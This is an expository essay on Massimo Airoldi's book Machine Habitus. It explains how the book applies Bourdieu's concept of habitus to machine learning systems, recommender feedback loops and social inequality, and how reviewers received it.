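# Massimo Airoldi's Machine Habitus: argument, structure and reception

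## The book, its author and the question it starts from

*Machine Habitus: Toward a Sociology of Algorithms* (2021) is a theoretical book of about 200 pages by the Italian sociologist Massimo Airoldi. Polity published it in Britain in December 2021 and in the United States in March 2022; reviewers usually date it 2022, the year in the imprint. The book is about machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from patterns in data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Airoldi proposes to study such software using habitus, a concept that the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) devised for people. Habitus means the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their social surroundings and that guide what they do without deliberate thought. Airoldi argues that a system that learns from traces of human behaviour also acquires dispositions, and that its outputs then help to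 reproduce the society that left those traces, including its inequalities.

Airoldi became interested in algorithms through his doctoral research at the University of Milan between 2014 and 2017. He studied musical taste on YouTube, particularly how Italian users set themselves apart from one another by what they listen to. He and some colleagues hoped to use YouTube's existing network of recommended videos as a map of musical culture. He later called that hope "quite an illusion" in a conversation with the researcher Ash Watson, which the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society published as *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The recommendations followed what people watched but also steered it, so YouTube had partly created the patterns the map would show. Airoldi then taught critical courses on platforms and algorithms at Emlyon, a business school in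 Lyon, before returning to the University of Milan as an assistant professor.

By his years in Lyon, Airoldi wanted to write a book on how automated systems help to reproduce social inequality, but he had no central argument. He told Rannisto and Tikka in *Konehabitus nyt! Bourdieulainen tutkimus algoritmien yhteiskunnassa*, an interview for the Finnish journal *Sosiologia*, that it came to him early one morning in the spring of 2019. He thought that the culture training data carry into a machine works as a kind of pseudo-habitus, through which a machine with no awareness of anything acquires a sort of practical sense. Polity, which had already published translations of Bourdieu, accepted the proposal, and Airoldi signed a contract that September. He had a year and a half to complete the book, spent half of that time reading, and did much of the writing under Covid lockdown. In the conversation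 with Watson, he recalled that the idea had first struck him as a possible metaphor, and he needs the whole book to show whether it is more than that.

### Habitus, field and capital

Bourdieu's best-known definition of habitus is hard to follow. It describes durable and "transposable" dispositions that are "structured structures predisposed to function as structuring structures", a phrase that Silva's review of *Machine Habitus* singles out. Taste in music makes the definition easier to understand. In the French surveys of the 1960s behind Bourdieu's book *Distinction*, university teachers tended to pick Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favourite works, and manual workers tended to pick *The Blue Danube*, though nobody had told either group what to like. A child who grows up with a piano in the house and parents who argue about performances comes to enjoy fugues. Her taste is structured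 because her family's position has formed it. Twenty years later she chooses concerts, friends and perhaps a husband by what feels right to her, and finds people who like waltzes a little embarrassing. Her taste is now structuring because it helps to maintain the distance between the classes. It is transposable because the same feel for what is fine and what is vulgar carries over to food, furniture and accents.

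The child never learned a rule and could not state one. If asked, she would sincerely say that she just likes Bach. Airoldi thinks Bourdieu's great merit was to show how culture invisibly steers people's lives in this way. He reads this influence as probabilistic, though Bourdieu is often accused of determinism.

The book repeatedly uses two related terms, field and capital. A field is an area of social life with its own rules, such as journalism or the art world, where people compete for position. Capital is any resource that counts in that competition, whether money, education and cultivated taste, or useful contacts.

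### Learning from examples

Suppose a programmer wants to keep junk out of an inbox. One way is to write rules, such as blocking every message that contains the word "lottery". With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. The program starts with arbitrary numerical weights on the features of a message, guesses whether each message is junk, compares the guess with the human mark, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, its guesses are good. The result is a long list of numbers that amounts to a rule nobody wrote. The numbers also reflect the habits of the people who marked the messages, such as what they found pushy and which languages looked foreign to them.

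Airoldi sees a resemblance to habitus here, because in both cases experience produces a practical competence that nobody has spelled out and that reflects where the experience came from. But a filter has no body, no childhood and nothing to gain or lose in any field. Airoldi acknowledges the first difference when he describes machine habitus to Rannisto and Tikka as an automatic body language without a body.

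Airoldi's *Machine Habitus* develops the parallel over five chapters:

1. "Why Not a Sociology of Algorithms?" argues that machine learning systems belong among the things sociologists study, and brings in Bourdieu.
2. "Culture in the Code" follows the ways in which society gets into such systems, through their makers and their data.
3. "Code in the Culture" takes the opposite direction and asks what the systems do to people once they are in use.
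4. "A Theory of Machine Habitus" defines the title concept and connects it with the boundaries between social groups.
5. "Techno-Social Reproduction" draws the argument together and sets out a programme of research.

### The child of Torpignattara

The book opens with IAQOS, an art project in Rome whose name stands for *Intelligenza Artificiale di Quartiere Open Source*, or open-source neighbourhood artificial intelligence. Salvatore Iaconesi, an engineer and artist who died in 2022, made it with Oriana Persico, his partner in life and in the duo Art is Open Source. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of their research centre, HER, places it in Torpignattara, "possibly the most multicultural neighbourhood in the city", and at the Pisacane primary school there. The Italian culture ministry paid for it from an urban regeneration fund.

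Iaconesi and Persico presented the program as a newborn. It had a birthday, 31 March 2019, and a party in a local bistro. Residents nicknamed it *er fijo de Torpigna*, Roman dialect for Torpigna's kid. They talked to it, wrote to it on social media, and left notes and drawings in boxes at thirty-three local businesses. The makers also planned for neighbours to take turns pushing it around in a stroller. Airoldi describes it going round the streets that way, on a tablet, talking with whoever it met.

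Language-analysis software that covered 54 languages turned this talk into a graph of connected words. In their chapter for Agrusti's collection *Educazione e intelligenza artificiale* (2023), Iaconesi and Persico give the example of *zenzero* (ginger), which party guests had told IAQOS various things about. The first connections were unexpected and rather poetic. As more talk came in, some links merged, others separated, and the most frequent forms began to stand out. Iaconesi and Persico described this as culture taking shape. The word *quartiere* (neighbourhood) gave a plainer result, which Persico read from the graph for Pizzimenti's *IAQOS, l’intelligenza artificiale che usa Big Data e fa psicoanalisi di quartiere* (2023). IAQOS had linked it to "us", Torpignattara and the local associations, and also to the Pisacane school and a problem with dirt, which a dictionary would not connect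 with the word.

Airoldi takes the case to show that a learning system learns to talk as people do in a particular place, so the same software would have turned out differently in a wealthy district of Rome. He extends the point to social position, arguing that the listening data behind a person's Spotify recommendations feel personal but reflect that person's place in society, much as the graph reflected Torpignattara. IAQOS's makers drew a similar lesson but were more worried. They warned that it could become racist if it learned from one overbearing person, and their remedy was to expose it to many people.

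Airoldi seems to oversimplify when he describes IAQOS as a simple chatbot that began as a blank slate, with no training apart from what the neighbourhood gave it. A few months of notes and street talk can hardly have taught a program to handle 54 languages. That ability must have come from ready-made tools built on other people's data. The example still works, since the graph's content was local, but IAQOS probably had two layers of learning, a general one from those tools and a local one from Torpignattara.

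### Social agents without minds

Airoldi accepts the usual objection that a program understands nothing, but denies that this prevents it from being a social agent. According to Silva, the first chapter sets aside the debates about machine consciousness and intelligence and asks how machines are socialized and how they then take part in society. In a later passage, quoted in Rödl's review of *Machine Habitus*, Airoldi writes that machines "have no consciousness or meaningful understanding of reality" but still contribute to the reproduction of society. Bourdieu's theory suits this position unusually well because it never located that reproduction in conscious thought, so a woman who likes Bach can contribute to it without thinking about class.

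Almost anything might meet so low a standard. A door closer also affects what people do, and the French sociologist Bruno Latour made one famous by treating it as a participant in social life. In *Why sociological theory matters in the age of algorithms* (2023), an essay for the *European Journal of Sociology*, Airoldi distinguishes machines by what people delegate to them. People delegate only the execution of a decision to a door closer, and the decision itself to an ordinary algorithm. They also let a machine learning system make and adjust the rules by which it decides, based on examples from users. He mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to tweet from the replies of Twitter users and became racist and sexist, though nobody at Microsoft had written a rule to that effect. The distinction seems reasonable, but it makes a machine's agency depend on how it acquired its behaviour,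 and some readers will expect the word "agent" to mean more than that.

The claim that machines have agency is not new either. Silva points out that critical research on algorithms had treated them as part of the social world for about a decade, and that Airoldi would have been too late if he had stopped there. Airoldi acknowledges this in a sentence Rödl quotes, saying that he aims "to restate the obvious in a sociologically less obvious fashion". He adds the question of how a machine's social environment shapes it. If machines are agents with a social history, two machines of identical design can differ as two people do, and a sociologist can study how each one's environment contributed to the difference.

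### Culture is wider than bias

When Airoldi was planning the book, most critics of algorithms wrote about bias. Iaconesi and Persico describe a typical case, a webcam feature that was meant to keep the user's face in focus but failed on anyone who wasn't white, because the company had trained it only on white faces. Airoldi considers this literature important, and he credits Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* with sociological insight, though he finds too little theory in them. But he thinks bias had taken over the whole conversation. He told Watson that if sociologists studied only people's prejudices and stereotypes, they would miss most of what sociology covers, including much that looks trivial but explains a great deal about how people behave.

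Computer scientists say "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that bad data make a bad model. Airoldi proposes "Society In, Society Out" instead. The older slogan implies that cleaner data would fix the model. In Airoldi's view no such data exist, because any record of human behaviour comes from people who occupy some position in society. The stronger part of his argument is that this also explains what machines do well. They translate books without understanding the language, and recommend music to experts without knowing any music history, because culture has entered the code. Airoldi therefore treats bias as the tip of an iceberg, since the process that gives a system its prejudices also gives it its competence.

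The graph from Torpignattara supports his point. The link between *quartiere* and dirt wrongs no one and would pass any test for discrimination, yet it is plainly a piece of local culture inside a machine. But "culture" covers everything the system has learned, without separating out the parts anybody should object to, whereas "bias" refers to a fault that an engineer can measure and a court can forbid. Airoldi still wants researchers to examine bias, but, in words that Silva quotes, "in light of the socio-cultural data contexts behind its formation".

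### Why a theory from before the internet

Airoldi admits that Bourdieu wrote almost nothing about technology. He gives his fullest explanation of why the sociology of algorithms should still begin with Bourdieu in his 2023 essay, a review of Ori Schwarz's *Sociological Theory for Digital Society*. In that book, which Polity published in 2021, the same year as *Machine Habitus*, Schwarz asks how far digital technology disrupts the classical theories of interaction, networks, power and labour. Airoldi admires the book but thinks Schwarz often overstates the disruption. For instance, Schwarz holds that online life has dissolved the bounded social situation that earlier sociologists studied. Airoldi replies that users usually manage to separate one online situation from another, as people did earlier with electronic media.

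More broadly, Airoldi disputes the assumption that each new technology calls for new concepts. One such "digitally native" idea is that streaming has made taste so personal and democratic that class distinction no longer shapes it. Airoldi answers that the evidence is usually messier. He expects this because technologies are products of the same societies that the classical theorists described, and do not change them from outside. The old theories should therefore still apply "after a little tuning". He adds that computer scientists who study "machine behaviour" now ask much the same questions as the sociologists of the last two centuries, though they admit to knowing no sociological theory.

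The reasoning is sound, though Airoldi cites only two books for the messy evidence, and one of them is *Machine Habitus*. It also establishes less than the book needs, because the survival of old theory is no reason to choose Bourdieu over anyone else. Airoldi mentions that the sociologist Elena Esposito has built an account of learning algorithms on Niklas Luhmann's theory instead. The case for Bourdieu has to rest on how closely a person who acquires a taste without ever learning a rule resembles a program that does something similar with data.

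## How machines take in culture and act on their users

Airoldi bases the outline of his second chapter, "Culture in the Code", on the sociological account of socialization, the process by which a person takes on the ways of a society. Sociologists usually divide it into two stages. Primary socialization happens in the family, where a child learns what everyone around her treats as obvious. Secondary socialization comes later, at school, at work and among friends, and prepares her for particular settings. Airoldi adds design before these two, which makes three steps of machine socialization, the process by which a system takes in cultural patterns. Rödl sets out the steps clearly in his review.

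### Design, training and adaptation

An imaginary music recommender can illustrate all three. First, engineers decide what it should do. They might want it to pick the songs that keep a subscriber listening longest, which are not always the songs she is gladdest to have heard. They also decide what counts as liking a song (playing it past the first thirty seconds, say) and which features of a track to record. Spotify uses measures such as danceability, energy and valence (roughly, how cheerful a track sounds), according to Bazan Royuela, whose thesis at Lund University examines TikTok's recommendations. Someone had to judge danceability worth measuring, and people with a different musical background would probably choose other features.

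Airoldi calls this layer the *deus in machina*, the god in the machine, and compares it to a person's genes because it exists before any experience and limits what experience can do. The comparison is loose because, unlike genes, this layer is designed by engineers, whose choices express the commercial goals and assumptions of a particular company. Some culture has therefore entered the code before anything like socialization begins.

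The second step is training on what Airoldi calls a global data context, the general data from which a system learns before it adapts to individual users. For the imaginary recommender, this could be the listening histories of several million earlier subscribers, plus a catalogue in which paid workers have tagged songs as "sad", "romantic" or "party". The recommender learns from these which songs tend to go together and which kinds of ballad the workers tagged as sad. In the phrase Rödl quotes, machines at this stage "acquire a sort of 'practical reason'" about what is generally relevant. Airoldi compares this step to primary socialization.

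In the third step the system adapts to a local data context, the data of its particular users. Suppose a new subscriber, Marta, plays a lot of Beyoncé in her first week. Another listener plays both Beyoncé and the Irish band Fontaines D.C., so the recommender suggests one of the band's songs to Marta. Bazan Royuela uses this pair of artists to explain collaborative filtering, a method that predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar habits. If Marta skips the song, the recommender adjusts its estimate of her taste. After a year, she and her brother get quite different suggestions from the same software. This adaptation is the counterpart of secondary socialization, though everything the recommender infers about Marta still depends on patterns it learned from other users.

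Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that Bourdieu probably overstated how rigid the early habitus is. He prefers the view of the French sociologist Bernard Lahire, who found that people's dispositions can change as they pass through many, sometimes conflicting, settings. A recommender that adjusts each time a user skips a song looks closer to Lahire's account than to Bourdieu's.

### Systems without labelled examples

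All three steps apply to supervised learning, in which people label the examples beforehand, as with the junk mail. An unsupervised program works without labels and might, for instance, group listeners with similar habits when no one has defined the groups. Airoldi holds that such systems skip the second step because, as Rödl reports, they lack a global data context. Airoldi seems to mean that, with no prepared set of examples, the system goes straight from its design to its users' data. A recommender that links two songs whenever the same users play both fits this description fairly well.

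As a general rule, though, it is doubtful. Many programs learn from huge general collections without any labels. Some learn which words are related from news articles, and large language models do much the same. In a conversation published by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, Airoldi contrasts IAQOS with more familiar systems and mentions Google News as an example of a global data set. A program trained on millions of news articles has surely had a primary socialization in his sense, whether or not the articles were labelled. His theory would work better if the second step depended on whether a system had learned from other people's data before it reached its users.

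### Why the trainers matter

Airoldi gives the people who produce and label data as much weight as the designers. He calls them trainers, a term that Cavalcante Silva explains covers anyone who prepares data for a machine, knowingly or not. *Algorithmic consumer culture* (Airoldi and Rokka, 2022) describes two such groups: low-paid "clickworkers", who annotate texts, images and sound recordings on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and ordinary consumers, who train commercial systems through their clicks and purchases, mostly without realizing it.

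Nobody writes the rule that a learning system follows, so the rule must come partly from the people behind its examples. Bazan Royuela describes a hiring program at Amazon that learned from the CVs of people in managerial jobs, most of them men, and came to favour male applicants. A sociologist who interviewed only the program's engineers could have missed the cause, which lay in earlier decisions about whom to hire and promote. In a passage from his last chapter that Rödl quotes, Airoldi writes that owners and designers supply goals and self-interested assumptions, while trainers supply habits, unspoken rules and prejudices.

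When labels concern people, they can depend partly on where and how the annotators grew up. Two annotators who would nearly always agree on whether a photograph contains a bicycle may well disagree on whether a comment is rude. *Discipline and Label* (2024), which also applies habitus to data annotation, argues that any account of how machine learning systems behave must therefore include the annotators' social position.

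But the same paper also asks whether annotators occupy a subordinate position, which complicates Airoldi's even-handed treatment of designers and trainers. Annotators usually choose among labels someone else wrote, and the client can reject their answers. Consumers have even less say in which of their actions a company counts. Trainers may therefore deserve as much study as designers without having as much power over the result.

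### How YouTube's related videos formed a loop

The third chapter, "Code in the Culture", turns from how systems learn to how they affect their users. Its main idea is the feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its next input. Airoldi took this idea partly from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The conversation with Watson shows why the idea appealed to Airoldi as a reader of Bourdieu. Habitus already works this way, and sociologists had been describing loops between people and society for over a century without using the word.

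Airoldi's standard example is the list of related videos that YouTube displayed beside whatever a user was watching. When he studied it, around 2015, YouTube treated two videos as related if many people watched both in the same session. It then suggested one to people watching the other, and many of them clicked. Each click put the two videos in the same session again and strengthened the link that had prompted it. YouTube has since moved to deep learning, which uses large neural networks, so the details are out of date, but the same loop arises wherever a system learns from behaviour that its own suggestions have influenced.

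The loop's strength depends on how many people follow the suggestions. Airoldi told Watson that related videos accounted for about 70% of YouTube views, but he credited the figure only to "other articles", and it is at best a rough guide to 2015. In print, Airoldi and Rokka call related videos the main source of views but give no percentage. They cite Airoldi's own 2016 study of YouTube music, which was designed to map links between videos, not to count where views came from. A very similar number became well known in January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then YouTube's head of product, said that recommendations drove more than 70% of the time people spent watching. Airoldi may have had that statement in mind, but it concerns time instead of views, covers every kind of recommendation, and describes a later version of the system.

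### A small example

An invented example, not Airoldi's, shows what such a loop can do. Suppose that after watching video A, 60 people have gone on to B and 40 to C, which matches their real tastes. YouTube therefore puts B at the top of the list. Of the next 100 viewers, 70 follow the top recommendation, and the other 30 choose for themselves and split 60/40 as before. B gains 88 views (70 + 18) and C gains 12.

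| New viewers so far | Went on to B | Went on to C | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 148 | 52 | 74% |
| 200 | 236 | 64 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 160 | 85% |

After *n* groups of 100 new viewers, B's share is (60 + 88*n*) / (100 + 100*n*), which tends to 88% as *n* grows. Nobody's taste has changed, but anyone who took the counts as a measure of taste would conclude that B was far more popular with this audience than it is.

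The outcome also depends on luck at the start. Suppose four of the first ten viewers happen to choose B and six choose C, even though 60% of the wider audience would still prefer B. C takes the top position and gains 82 of every 100 new views, so B's share falls towards 18%. From the record, people would seem to prefer C by more than four to one, although most would have chosen B.

The exaggeration comes from the extra attention that the top position attracts, so a loop does not always exaggerate. If the 70 followers split between B and C in proportion to the existing counts, instead of all taking the top suggestion, B would gain 42 views from them and 18 from the independent viewers, and its share would stay at 60%. YouTube's list offered many videos at once, and real viewers presumably fell somewhere between these two patterns. How steeply their attention dropped down the list therefore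 matters to Airoldi's argument about as much as the 70% does.

### What the YouTube studies found

Airoldi's early article *You might also be interested in* treats the recommender as both an influence on users' experience and a new source of data on where popular culture is heading. *Follow the algorithm* (Airoldi, Beraldo and Gandini, 2016) mainly uses it as a source of data. The researchers started from music videos and followed YouTube's suggestions from one to the next until they had a network of 22,141 videos. Network analysis split it into 50 tightly connected clusters of videos that had a good deal in common. Seven of the clusters reflected what people used the music for more than any conventional genre, as a collection of songs to fall asleep to would. Airoldi and his colleagues called the clusters "crowd-generated music categories" and attributed them to the viewers and the algorithm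 together.

Airoldi later called the hope of mapping musical culture an illusion because listening patterns were attributed to both listeners and YouTube. Listeners may have wanted to hear one sleep song after another, or they may have fallen asleep while YouTube played whatever came next.

Airoldi returned to the question in *The techno-social reproduction of taste boundaries on digital platforms* (2021), using data he had collected in 2015. The data cover 14,865 music videos and 202,509 users, starting from songs in the Italian digital charts. The recommender mostly linked videos of the same genre, and most users also kept within genres, although some genres had firmer boundaries than others. Airoldi attributes this to two causes that reinforce each other. Social background shapes people's taste before they open YouTube, and the recommendations then circulate music along much the same lines.

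The findings count against the idea that online listening dissolves genres, at least for Italian chart music. They are weaker evidence for the loop. Hip-hop fans would produce a cluster of hip-hop videos even if none of them had ever clicked on a suggestion, and data from a single year cannot show whether genre boundaries were becoming stronger. Researchers on the University of Milan's ALGOFEED project, which draws on *Machine Habitus*, call the usual claims about the cultural effects of such loops "largely speculative" and aim to follow how recommendations affect people's consumption over time. The effects of these loops on consumer culture were still among the open questions in STS Italia's *Panel 23* (2025), a conference session on the subject.

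### Four kinds of interaction

Airoldi argues that users also train the machine in this loop, for example by skipping a song or hiding an advertisement, rather than just going where it sends them. Airoldi and Rokka point out that even a distracted, unreflective reaction counts as feedback and changes what the person sees next. Airoldi also told Rannisto and Tikka that algorithms make naive mistakes and that people belong to networks of social relations. He thinks it is wrong to imagine an algorithm manipulating each person in complete isolation.

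The third chapter describes the possible interactions between users and machine learning systems along two dimensions. Information asymmetry is the gap between the usable data a system holds about the user and what the user knows about the system. Cultural alignment is the fit between the system's outputs and the dispositions of its user or society. It is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI do what people intend. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of interaction, shown here with illustrative examples.

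| | Outputs fit the user's dispositions | Outputs do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **High information asymmetry** | *Reinforcement*: a fan of Italian pop lets YouTube play related videos all evening and hears more Italian pop. | *Transformation*: a streaming service works jazz into the playlists of a listener who never chose it, and she gradually comes to like it without knowing why it appeared. |
| **Low information asymmetry** | *Co-production*: pop fans who understand how Twitter picks its trending topics repost a hashtag about their idol until it tops the list. | *Disillusionment*: a young woman keeps getting advertisements for pregnancy tests and concludes that the system has registered little beyond her age and sex. |

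The two examples in the bottom row come from research that Airoldi and Rokka discuss. The Italian fans got their favourites onto the national list of trends and then the worldwide one. The advertisements annoyed the women who received them because the stereotype was so easy to recognize.

These examples also show a weakness in the first dimension. In Rödl's account, asymmetry is low either when the user is well aware of how the algorithm works or when the algorithm has little information about the user. The fans are in the first situation and the young woman is mostly in the second. A beginner on her first day with a new service is also in the second, since the service has no data on her and she has no idea how it works. Asymmetry is therefore low, but if she happens to like the first song, it would be strange to say that she and the machine had produced the result together. Recording the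 user's understanding of the algorithm separately from the algorithm's data on the user would avoid this problem, but the table would be less neat.

### Moving between the types, and measuring them

A user can pass through all four types on one service. Marta's first suggestions may be poor because the recommender has little data about her, which is disillusionment. A few months later, it has enough data to play her what she likes, and the interaction becomes reinforcement. If the company then promotes jazz and she goes along with it without noticing, the interaction becomes transformation. She may later learn how her skips and replays affect the list and start using them deliberately, like people who play children's songs only on someone else's account. She is then close to co-production.

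Transformation is probably the least stable of the four. If it succeeds, Marta comes to like jazz, and the playlist that once departed from her taste now fits it. If it fails, she skips the jazz and the recommender offers less of it. Either way the misalignment shrinks, so a researcher who arrives late may find only reinforcement. Alignment can also vary over much shorter periods. Bazan Royuela studied TikTok users aged 18 to 29 through interviews, observation and screen recordings. He emphasizes that people scroll differently when tired, worried or newly in love. He found that their encounters with the recommender went well when its suggestions matched their interests, their needs at that stage of life, and their cultural capital.

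The other dimension also has a social pattern. Airoldi and Rokka describe the awareness needed to see through a platform's methods as a privilege of digitally literate consumers. If so, people with more education should move into the bottom row more easily, and two listeners with the same taste could relate quite differently to the same recommender.

Placing a real case in the table would take at least three measurements. A researcher could estimate how much the system can infer about the user by testing how well the platform's data predict her next choice, and could use a questionnaire to test how much she understands about the system. Cultural alignment is the hardest to measure because it requires evidence of her taste from outside the platform. Earlier recommendations have already influenced her listening history, and ALGOFEED describes such data as systematically "confounded" by the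 system's own outputs. An interview before she joined the service or a record of what she plays elsewhere would be better evidence.

The researcher would then have to repeat the measurements, because the table covers change as well as fit. Airoldi suggested to Rannisto and Tikka that browser extensions could record what platforms recommend and compare it with what users do, over time and on a large scale. This would show Marta's playlists and her listening moving closer together. To find out which had moved, the researcher would also need similar listeners who received no recommendations or random ones.

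## Machine habitus and the reproduction of society

Airoldi does not define machine habitus until the fourth chapter, "A Theory of Machine Habitus". As Rödl quotes him, it is "the set of cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system", which the system acquires through "data-driven socialization processes".

*Dispositions and propensities* are tendencies. The numbers in Marta's recommender make it likely to suggest Fontaines D.C. when a listening history looks a certain way, though no rule links the band to Beyoncé. This tendency exists even when Marta isn't using the recommender, just as a glass is fragile even when nobody is dropping it.

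The word *cultural* narrows the definition. A program that learns to predict turbine bearing failures from vibration readings has dispositions, but hardly cultural ones. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, is a harder case. People invented the game, and the program has a recognizable style of play, but it did not learn from human players' habits, so the definition seems to exclude it.

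Strictly speaking, the term *data-driven* excludes the engineers' choices, Airoldi's *deus in machina*, from machine habitus, because they come before any data. They are still culture in the code. The exclusion agrees with his comparison of design to genes, since nobody counts genes as habitus. But it is awkward, because a decision to reward long listening may affect what Marta hears as much as anything the recommender has learned.

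### How far the comparison with people goes

Machine habitus forms and operates much like human habitus, but the resemblance is much weaker where Bourdieu's account relies on a person who has to live with the results. Bourdieu compared habitus to a computer program in a 1990 interview, as Marc Barbeta Viñas (2023) notes in his review of the book for a Spanish sociology journal. A learning system fits that comparison better than an ordinary program does, because an ordinary program's rules are written by somebody.

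The resemblance is strongest in practical knowledge. A jazz pianist improvising on an unfamiliar tune has no written part to follow, but she stays within what she has absorbed from other tunes. Bourdieu called this regulated improvisation, and Airoldi applies the phrase to machines. Nobody has programmed a music recommender with a playlist for someone who likes Beyoncé, Gregorian chant and Turkish psychedelia, but it still uses the patterns in its data to produce one, perhaps one that no listener has had before.

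Bourdieu's dispositions also carry over from music to furniture, which Marta's recommender doesn't cover. A language model trained on text about almost everything comes closer, but Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that a simple spam filter and a large language model are not very different for his purposes, since both learn from cultural traces and repeat the order in them. However, their dispositions differ a good deal in how widely they carry over, and a concept borrowed from Bourdieu should account for that.

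The body matters to Bourdieu because it both stores and displays dispositions. Romele and Rodighiero (2020), in *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, cite his 1962 article on French peasants, in which an old villager remembers men who walked with bowed legs and bent arms, as if wielding a scythe. Townspeople were quick to notice the heavy gait, which in Bourdieu's account hurt a peasant's chances of finding a wife. A server can also store dispositions, and users may learn to recognize a platform's typical suggestions, but a recommender loses nothing when it plays the wrong song.

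Human and machine habitus also differ in consciousness. Habitus works without deliberate thought, but people can notice their dispositions, feel ashamed of them and sometimes resist them. Bourdieu hoped sociology would help them do so. According to Barbeta Viñas, Airoldi sees machines as unaware of the harm they may cause. If a listener plays sad songs all day and feels worse for it, the recommender receives only data that count as success.

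Human and machine habitus both change with experience, and both can lag behind events. Bourdieu described people whose dispositions were formed in a world that no longer existed. A recommender trained before a pandemic might likewise keep offering commuting playlists to people who now work at home. But the two change in very different ways, since a company can copy a trained system, restore last month's version, or delete it and train another. This makes machines easier to study than people, because a researcher with access could give two copies of one system different data and compare the results.

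Machine habitus also depends on a platform, and platforms, in a phrase Silva quotes, "modulate possibilities of action". Marta's recommender can register that she skipped something but not that she sighed, and it can act only by filling places in a list. People also face limits set by others, but Marta keeps her taste when she cancels her subscription. The company controls the recommender and much of the field in which it acts, and no school or employer has that much control over a person.

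### Digital habitus

Romele and Rodighiero applied the concept of habitus to machine learning a year before Airoldi's book appeared. They call learning algorithms "habitus machines", and reach the idea through a dispute between Bourdieu and Latour. Latour pictured society as a flat network, in which an observer can follow each actor from link to link without assuming any classes or structures above them. He thought the early social web confirmed this. Romele and Rodighiero reply that this picture became outdated once companies began analysing users' data on a large scale. Following the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold, they date the start of the "Data Wars" to April 2007, when Google bought the advertising firm DoubleClick for $3.1 billion. Behind the interface, companies now sort people into groups much as Bourdieu sorted his survey respondents.

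Romele and Rodighiero call the result "personalization without personality". A service breaks a person down into separate tastes and habits, then regroups these into clusters shared with other people. This process leaves out personality, which the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon understood as the style that gives one person's life its coherence. Their main example is the dating app Tinder, which used to give each user an "Elo score", named after the chess rating system, and favoured matches between people with similar scores. Users therefore tended to meet, and perhaps to want, the partners their status allowed them, which is also how Bourdieu thought class worked. Tinder has dropped the score, but Romele and Rodighiero think its replacement still brings together people who are socially alike.

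Airoldi agrees with much of this. He writes, in a passage Silva quotes, that "there is nothing personal in automated music recommendation", because taste is a product of shared social conditions. But while Romele and Rodighiero argue that the machine produces and reproduces habitus in its users, Airoldi attributes a habitus to the machine itself and traces it to the annotators and consumers behind the data. Romele and Rodighiero also deliberately set aside what users contribute to their own digital habitus, and call the outcome a "Dark Bourdieu", meaning Bourdieu's theory without its aim of emancipation. Airoldi instead makes users' reactions half of the feedback loop.

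Their evidence is partly visual. In *Distinction*, Bourdieu used a statistical technique called correspondence analysis to plot tastes as unconnected points on a map. Some machine learning tools draw similar maps, while researchers inspired by Latour draw networks with visible links. This likeness mostly concerns how analysts display data. Airoldi's YouTube studies use network graphs, supposedly Latour's format, and still find the clusters of taste that Bourdieu would have expected.

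### How symbolic boundaries become social ones

Airoldi then connects machine habitus with inequality through two kinds of boundary. Symbolic boundaries are the distinctions people draw between kinds of people and things, such as serious music and trash. Airoldi also finds them in the rankings and associations that algorithms produce. Social boundaries are the unequal access to resources that can follow. *Boundary processes* (Pachucki, Pendergrass and Lamont, 2007) describes social boundaries as more durable and institutionalized than symbolic ones.

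Rödl reports two ways a ranking can have a social effect. It can do so directly, as when Tinder's score influenced who met whom, or through capital. Suppose a recommender groups a singer with background music for cafés. She reaches few attentive listeners, so she earns little, gets no reviews, and lacks the money and reputation to make a different kind of record.

Credit scores can affect decisions well beyond lending. Romele and Rodighiero take this example from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who call the advantage of a good score "übercapital". Lenders use credit scores to separate reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. Employers and landlords then treat the scores as a sign of general trustworthiness, so a person with a low score may lose a job or a flat. Without the job, she may miss her next payment and end up with an even lower score.

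Many symbolic boundaries never become social boundaries. YouTube's cluster of songs to fall asleep to, for example, probably disadvantages nobody. A ranking seems to become a social boundary when someone who controls a resource acts on it, and that person may well be a landlord who has never seen the algorithm.

### Four boundary processes

The chapter ends with four scenarios of how boundaries might develop. Like the earlier table of interactions, the scenarios are divided into reinforcement and transformation, but the other dimension is scale instead of information asymmetry. At the user level, a system adapts to individuals through their local data. At the platform level, its general data and design affect everybody.

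| | Reinforcement | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| **User level** | *Differentiation*: a filter bubble gives each user more of what already suits her. | *Fragmentation*: suggestions nudge individual users towards things they do not know. |
| **Platform level** | *Normalization*: Google's autocomplete offers people common ways to finish a search. | *Reconfiguration*: Instagram starts ranking posts by algorithm. |

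Silva calls the third process "mobilization", almost certainly by mistake, since Rödl calls it "normalisation" and Barbeta Viñas calls it *normalización* in Spanish.

A filter bubble is a personalized selection that shows people mainly what they already like or believe. It is better treated as an illustration of differentiation than as an established fact. Airoldi's 2023 essay cites Axel Bruns's book *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* for evidence that reality is more complicated. Fragmentation may affect only a few listeners. If a service persuades some fans of Italian pop to try opera, the boundary between the two audiences becomes slightly more porous, but most people stay on their own side.

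Normalization works through repetition. When many people have finished a question the same way, autocomplete suggests that ending to the next person, who accepts it because it saves typing. The wording then becomes more common, along with any stereotype it contains. Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that autocomplete in messaging apps shapes everyday language.

Airoldi orders the processes by how much they affect the distribution of power in a field, from differentiation, which affects it least, to reconfiguration, which affects it most. Like Bourdieu, he considers change in a field unlikely, especially change that would rearrange its parts. Instagram brought about a change of this kind in 2016, when it stopped showing posts chronologically and began ranking them by predicted interest. Anyone could previously reach followers by posting at the right moment, but after the change success depended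 on attracting the reactions that raised a post's ranking.

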